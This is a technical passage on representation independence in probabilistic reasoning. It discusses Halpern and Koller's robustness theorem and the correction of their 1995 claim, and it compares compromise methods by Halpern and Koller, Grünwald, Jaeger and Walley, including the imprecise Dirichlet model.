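### Nontrivial procedures and robustness

Halpern and Koller show that some nontrivial methods are representation independent, although their paper is often summarized as saying that none are. They give two examples, one of which is a procedure for countable state spaces. When the knowledge base contains only the statement that some event is certain, the procedure adds that every possibility left open has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In all other cases, it is the same as entailment.

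The other procedure, for finite spaces, goes further. If the knowledge base consists only of the statement that some event has a probability of at least 1/4, the procedure concludes that the probability is at least 1/3. For any other knowledge base, it concludes only what is entailed. The rule is not useful in practice, but it gives matching answers in every representation, because a faithful embedding turns "at least 1/4" for one event into "at least 1/4" for its translation.

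The argument from disjoint events does not apply to this rule because the knowledge base is about the same event as the conclusion. Translating that event as "red" or "blue" gives a knowledge base about that color, so no single knowledge base leads the procedure to raise the bound for both.

Halpern and Koller could exclude such rules only with a stronger requirement, *robustness*. Suppose we add a second state space to the original and impose a constraint that connects the two, but leaves possible exactly the same distributions over the original states as before. A robust procedure gives the same conclusions about the original space with or without the constraint. Defining "colorful" as "red, blue or green" is a constraint of this kind, and it changes the maximum entropy answer, so maximum entropy is not robust. It does satisfy special cases of robustness, since adding unmentioned propositions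 or unrelated information does not change its conclusions about the original space.

Theorem 3.4 states that every robust procedure is essentially entailment for every knowledge base it accepts. The theorem assumes that the procedure accepts constraints that put a probability within a range, still accepts a knowledge base when a second state space is added, and accepts the combination of any two knowledge bases it accepts. These assumptions are mild, and maximum entropy satisfies them when restricted to closed sets of distributions, which include their own boundaries.

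The proof connects many copies of a situation so that the procedure's conclusion can hold for any one copy but not for all of them together. An example for the rule that raises 1/4 to 1/3 uses twenty events, each known to have a probability of at least 1/4. It also uses a lottery that draws six of twenty tickets, with unknown odds, and twenty coins of unknown bias. Event 1 happens exactly when ticket 1 is drawn and coin 1 lands heads, and likewise for the others.

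This adds no information about any single event. Suppose the lottery always draws ticket 1 and picks the other five at random, so that each other ticket has a 5/19 chance. If the coins for those tickets land heads 95 percent of the time, the other nineteen events each have probability exactly 1/4, while event 1 can have any probability from 1/4 to 1, depending on the bias of coin 1. A robust procedure that concluded "at least 1/3" for a single event would therefore have to conclude it for all twenty. Each ticket would then have at least a 1/3 chance, and the chances would add up to at least 6.67, but they must add up to exactly 6 because the lottery draws six tickets.

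Robustness implies representation independence, given further mild assumptions about which knowledge bases the procedure accepts. The reverse is false, because the rule that raises 1/4 to 1/3 is representation independent but not robust.

### The error in the 1995 version

In the 1995 conference version of the paper, Halpern and Koller claimed that a representation-independent procedure is essentially entailment for all knowledge bases if it also satisfies a minimal condition about ignoring irrelevant information. This condition is strictly weaker than robustness. Jaeger showed in 1996 that the claim was false; a counterexample can be built along the lines of the rule that raises 1/4 to 1/3. Halpern and Koller acknowledged the error in a footnote to the 2004 paper and added that the result seems to need "the full strength of robustness".

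The 2004 abstract is still close to the old claim. Halpern and Koller write there that any representation-independent procedure that "ignores irrelevant information is essentially entailment, in a precise sense". That is true if ignoring irrelevant information means robustness, but false if it means ignoring facts about unconnected variables, which is how many readers will understand it. Jaeger describes a variant of maximum entropy that is representation independent, ignores such facts, and still gives life on Mars a probability of 0.5 in both vocabularies.

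### Are the translations reasonable?

Representation independence requires the same answers after every faithful embedding, and some faithful embeddings look strange. Halpern and Koller raise this objection themselves with an example in abstract symbols, restated here in terms of spies. One vocabulary has the property "is a spy" and a name for one person, Dana. The other adds a hundred more names. The embedding translates "$x$ is a spy" as "$x$ is a spy, and so are all the people with the hundred added names".

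The knowledge base "someone is a spy" now becomes "someone is a spy, and so are the bearers of all hundred names". The embedding is faithful because all hundred names could belong to one person, so the new statement still guarantees only that there is at least one spy. But it seems reasonable to suspect Dana more after hearing the second statement, especially in a small town. Many reasoning systems treat different names as referring to different people, and in those systems the two statements clearly differ.

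Halpern and Koller accept that faithfulness does not always match our idea of a reasonable change of representation. They reply that a better definition would probably not help, since their proof techniques worked for every definition they tried. They also point out that the color argument uses only "very natural" embeddings.

The argument also works without odd translations such as "colorful" to "colorless". Suppose again that the probability of "colorful" is above 0.3. Then the probabilities of red, blue and green are each above 0.3, so the probability of "red, blue or green" is above 0.9. Since "red, blue or green" is a translation of "colorful", the probability of "colorful" must also be above 0.9. Repeating the first step puts each of the three colors above 0.9, for an impossible total above 2.7.

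Even here, the translation combines a renaming with a refinement. The refinement divides "not red" into blue, green and colorless, which is hard to object to. The renaming treats the question "is it red?" like "is it colorful?", although "red" and "colorful" mean different things. This is reasonable for a procedure that can use only the form of the knowledge base, but a procedure that could use the meanings of words might treat the two questions differently. Two later papers support similar conclusions. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proved for simple formal languages that any relation of evidential support that goes beyond entailment must favor some properties over others before there is any evidence. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, showed that no probability distribution stays the same under all symmetric redescriptions of a quantity between 0 and 1, and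 concluded that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution.

The reply is weaker for the theorem about independence. Its proof uses a translation that turns "a letter arrived" into "it was a wet day in spring or a dry day in another season", which is not a natural way to describe the mail. The proof needs a translation that mixes variables in this way, because Halpern and Koller also construct a procedure that assumes a form of independence and is unaffected by faithful translations that keep separate variables separate. Someone who rejects translations that mix variables can therefore keep default independence, but still has to answer the color argument, which doesn't depend on mixing variables.

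## Methods that keep part of the independence

Halpern and Koller's procedure for keeping default independence is one case of a general method they call selective invariance. The user decides which changes of representation should not affect the answers and chooses starting distributions accordingly. Grünwald, Jaeger and the statistician Peter Walley developed other compromises, each of which gives up something different.

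### Matching the priors

In selective invariance, the user supplies one or more distributions for each state space, called priors. Given a knowledge base, the method replaces each prior with the distribution that satisfies the knowledge base and has the smallest relative entropy from that prior. It then concludes whatever holds in all the resulting distributions. A single uniform prior gives maximum entropy. Taking every distribution as a prior gives entailment, because the method leaves a prior unchanged if it already satisfies the knowledge base.

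Two distributions *correspond* under an embedding if they give each event and its translation the same probability. Two sets of distributions correspond if every member of each corresponds to a member of the other. Halpern and Koller proved (Theorem 6.9) that the method gives the same conclusions before and after a faithful embedding exactly when the two sets of priors correspond.

One half of the proof is short. With an empty knowledge base the method returns the priors themselves, so any mismatch between them shows up immediately. The other half uses a standard property of relative entropy. Suppose each old state $i$ becomes a group of new states. Let $q$ be the prior on the new list and $p$ any other distribution on it, and write $Q_i$ and $P_i$ for the total probabilities they give to group $i$. Then

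$$D(p\,\|\,q) = D(P\,\|\,Q) + \sum_i P_i\, D(p_{|i}\,\|\,q_{|i}),$$

where $p_{|i}$ and $q_{|i}$ are the distributions within group $i$. A translated knowledge base constrains only the totals $P_i$. The method can therefore make the second term zero by keeping the prior's proportions inside each group, and what remains is the same minimization as on the old list.

Suppose we learn that an object is colorful with probability at least 0.6.

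| States and prior | "Colorful" before | "Colorful" after |
|---|---|---|
| Colorful, colorless: 1/2 each | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Red, blue, green, colorless: 1/4 each | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Red, blue, green: 1/6 each; colorless: 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first two rows give different answers because of the uniform prior, not the updating. Their uniform priors do not correspond, whereas the prior in the last row corresponds to the one in the first and gives the same answer. Uniform priors correspond only when an embedding splits every old state into the same number of parts, which is why such splits leave the maximum entropy answer unchanged.

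Someone who cannot choose between 0.5 and 0.75 as a starting point can use both, and then conclude in both vocabularies that the probability is either 0.6 or 0.75. But each further translation allowed may enlarge the set of priors. If "colorful" may also become "red", "blue" or "green", the color argument shows that the set must contain priors that make "colorful" arbitrarily improbable. Halpern and Koller note that to allow every faithful embedding, the set must include every distribution that gives probability 0 only to impossible events and probability 1 only to certain events, and the method is then essentially entailment.

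The method therefore lets the user balance strong conclusions against invariance, but the user must still choose the priors, as with Jaynes's $m(x)$.

### Keeping variables separate

To get default independence, Halpern and Koller use as priors all the distributions in which the variables are independent of one another. For example, suppose we know that a bird flies with probability at least 0.9. Entailment alone gives no useful conclusion about red birds, since the birds that do not fly might be exactly the red ones. Under these priors, "red" starts out independent of "bird" and "fly". The update changes only the joint probabilities of "bird" and "fly", so "red" remains independent of them, and a red bird also flies with probability at least 0.9.

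By Theorem 6.11, this procedure is invariant under faithful embeddings that translate each variable separately, and under reordering of the variables. In the example of the wet day and the letter, dividing "letter" into "bill" and "postcard" does not change any conclusion about "wet" and "letter". The procedure still infers that the two variables agree with probability at least 1/3.

The translation that turns "the variables agree" into "the day was in spring" mixes the two variables, and it does change the procedure's answer. In the new vocabulary, the season is a separate variable that we know nothing about, so the procedure puts no lower bound on the probability of spring.

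The drawback is that the grouping of states into variables now matters. If one four-valued variable records the season, the priors include every distribution over the four seasons. If two yes-or-no variables record the same four states, say "warm half of the year" and "days getting longer", the procedure assumes that these two are independent. This drawback is acceptable where the variables are separate in the world, as rain and mail are, but more serious where somebody divided a single quantity into variables for convenience.

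### Fixing the weights, or limiting the questions

Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, uses betting to explain the dependence on representation. In a lottery where every ticket costs the same and every winning ticket pays the same, a bettor divides all their money among the tickets in each round. If the bettor knows the true probabilities, the money grows fastest in the long run when they divide it in proportion to those probabilities. If the bettor knows only that the true distribution is one that the knowledge base allows, dividing the money according to the maximum entropy distribution gives the highest guaranteed growth rate.

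With three outcomes and no constraints, maximum entropy gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 for Mr. X, who can tell all three apart, and 1/2 for Mrs. Y, who can only tell outcome 1 from the other two. In the betting version, X must buy two tickets to cover outcomes 2 and 3, while Y covers them with one ticket at the same price. They are playing different games, and each has the right strategy for their own. If Y's calculation gives the combined outcome weight 2, her ticket for it pays half as much, and she also gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3.

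Grünwald proved that if one fixes a base measure and carries it over to the new list, maximum entropy gives the same answers about everything both lists can express, provided the new list can still express the constraints. For finite lists, the base measure plays the role of Jaynes's $m(x)$.

When the physics of the problem supplies no measure, Grünwald proposes giving equal weights to the values of the quantity that the knowledge base constrains, and asking only about things that quantity determines. Suppose a survey scores each answer as −1 (against), 0 (neither) or +1 (in favor), and we know only that the average score is 0. Maximum entropy gives each answer a probability of 1/3. If the survey instead splits "neither" into "undecided" and "indifferent", there are four answers, and the probability of "in favor" falls to 1/4. Grünwald's proposal puts equal weights on the three scores, so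 "in favor" has a probability of 1/3 in both versions of the survey.

The score does not determine whether a person is undecided, so "undecided" can have any probability between 0 and 1/3, depending on how one divides the probability of the score 0. Grünwald considers any particular guess in such cases "basically arbitrary" and advises against using maximum entropy for them.

An answer can be the same on every list and still be wrong. In the real survey, for example, 45 percent might be in favor and 45 percent against. Grünwald therefore distinguishes answers that are merely the same on every list from answers that are guaranteed to be correct. The guaranteed answers are averages of weighted sums of the constrained quantities, possibly plus a constant. Here they include little more than the average score, which we already knew.

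The proposal also depends on the scale that supplied the information. If the survey had used five scores from −2 to +2, again with an average of 0, the two favorable scores would have a total probability of 2/5. This dependence is less troubling than dependence on the list, since a different scale provides different information. The proposal needs a constrained quantity, so without constraints it gives no answer to the question about "colorful".

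### The coarsest list that expresses the constraints

Jaeger lets the knowledge base choose the list. The method has three steps:

1. Merge states into groups, as coarsely as possible, while the constraints can still be written in terms of the groups alone.
2. Apply maximum entropy to the groups.
3. Accept every distribution over the original states that gives the groups these probabilities.

Two states belong in the same group if one can always move their combined probability onto either of them without changing whether the knowledge base allows the distribution. Jaeger proved that there is always exactly one coarsest grouping. If the constraints are linear inequalities, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time.

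In the Mars example, the bound of 0.9 does not distinguish between the three states with plant or animal life, so they merge into one group. This leaves two groups, "life" and "no life", and the probability of life is 0.5, as it was with the single proposition "life". If life is instead defined by two conditions, such as having a metabolism and reproducing, only one of the four states satisfies both. Ordinary maximum entropy then gives 0.25, but Jaeger's method still gives 0.5. The same construction, applied to the center-of-mass rule, keeps the biased coin at 0.75 whether or not the vocabulary contains the word "quarter".

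This method does not require the user to choose a prior or a measure, but it often gives a range where maximum entropy gives a single number. For the probability of plant life on Mars, it gives only the range from 0 to 0.5. By Paris's result on atomicity, some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

A second drawback is that a small change in a constraint can change the answer abruptly. Suppose the probability of life is constrained to be at most $1-e$. For every positive $e$ up to 0.5, the method gives life a probability of 0.5. When $e=0$, the constraint excludes nothing, all the states merge into one group, and the method yields no conclusion. Jaeger's defense is that a constraint sets a numerical limit and also introduces a concept, here "life", which the reasoner must then take into account.

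That defense is hard to accept when the constraint adds almost no information. Suppose we add to the bound of 0.9 on life that the probability of plant life is at most 0.89. The groups are now "plant life", "animal life only" and "no life". Each gets a probability of 1/3, so the probability of life rises from 0.5 to 0.67. An added bound of 0.9 would have followed from the first one and changed nothing. The method's earlier answer already gave plant life a probability of at most 0.5, which satisfies the new bound. Adding a constraint that the maximum entropy answer already satisfies never changes that answer. This property is called obstinacy, and Jaeger lists it among the principles that his variant loses.

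The variant keeps the principle that information about unconnected variables should make no difference. This is consistent with Theorem 4.16, which rules out the stronger property of exact independence from variables that the knowledge base leaves unconstrained. In the example of the wet day and the letter, Jaeger's method groups the states into "wet" and "dry" and gives each a probability of 0.5. It then allows any relation between rain and letters, including letters arriving only on wet days. The probability that the variables agree can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, so the proof lacks the lower bound it requires.

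If we also know that the probability of a letter is at most 0.9, all four combinations of the two variables become separate groups, each with a probability of 1/4, and the variables are independent. The method assumes independence between these variables only when the knowledge base constrains both.

### Learning from observations with an unknown list

Walley (1996) started from data instead of constraints. His standard example is a closed bag of marbles. Someone who has not yet drawn any may not know which colors are possible, and so cannot list the outcomes. Walley therefore required that conclusions drawn from observations not depend on the list of outcomes used to record them.

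Standard Bayesian rules do not meet this requirement. Laplace's rule, for example, adds one imaginary observation to each category before calculating proportions. If 3 of 10 marbles were red, the probability that the next one is red is 4/12 when the categories are "red" and "other", and 4/15 when they are red and four other colors. With four shades of red and "other", the rule adds four imaginary red marbles, and the probability is 7/15.

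Bernard's lecture on Walley's method, *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2006), compares several such rules. One of them, by Perks, adds one imaginary observation in total and divides it equally among the categories. Its answers vary less, but they still depend on the list of categories.

| Categories | Laplace | Perks | Walley, $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, other | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Red and four other colors | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
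| Four shades of red, other | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.42 |

Walley fixes the total number of imaginary observations, $s$, and allows every way of dividing it among the categories. Each division is a *Dirichlet prior*, a standard kind of distribution over the unknown proportions in the bag. If a share $t$ of the imaginary observations is red, and $n$ of $N$ real ones were, the probability that the next marble is red is

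$$\frac{n + st}{N+s} .$$

Since $t$ can be anything between 0 and 1, the probability ranges from $n/(N+s)$ to $(n+s)/(N+s)$. With $n=3$, $N=10$ and $s=2$, the range is 3/12 to 5/12. The number of categories does not appear in the formula. Splitting "red" into shades divides its share of the imaginary observations among them, but their total share can still take any value between 0 and 1. The sets of priors on the two lists therefore correspond, much as in selective invariance. Halpern and Koller cite Walley's model as a related approach.

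Before any draws, the interval runs from 0 to 1, so the model implies nothing about the color of the first marble. The width of the interval is $s/(N+s)$, which falls to one half after $s$ observations, so it also shows how much evidence there is. If 100 of 200 drawn marbles are red, Laplace's rule with two categories gives 1/2, the same as before the first draw. With $s=2$, Walley's interval narrows over the same draws from between 0 and 1 to between 0.495 and 0.505.

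The user still has to choose $s$. As $s$ approaches zero, the interval shrinks to a single number, the observed proportion $n/N$. This number does not depend on the list, but relying on it would be badly overconfident, since drawing one red marble would imply that every marble in the bag is red. As $s$ grows without limit, the data stop affecting the interval. Bernard gives 1 and 2 as the suggested values. One argument for choosing at least 1 is that the two most extreme priors with $s=1$ reproduce the upper and lower confidence limits of non-Bayesian statistics for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

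Coolen and Augustin, in *Learning from multinomial data*, developed an alternative that also gives lower and upper probabilities and assumes nothing about the number of categories. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) lists Walley's model among the many alternatives to standard Bayesian methods.

Walley's model does not depend on how one divides the colors, but it can depend on how one describes a series of draws. For example, it limits the probability that exactly one of the first two marbles is red. By the formula with $s=2$, the first marble is red with probability $t$, and the second is then not red with probability $2(1-t)/3$. The opposite order has the same probability, so the total is $4t(1-t)/3$, which is never more than 1/3. The model thus rules out a probability of 1/2 before anyone has drawn a marble, although 1/2 is the correct value for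 a large bag in which half the marbles are red. Bernard notes that some events have informative prior probabilities of this kind for any finite $s$. By Theorem 4.11, a method independent of every faithful relisting of the four possible results of two draws could not yield such a conclusion without data.
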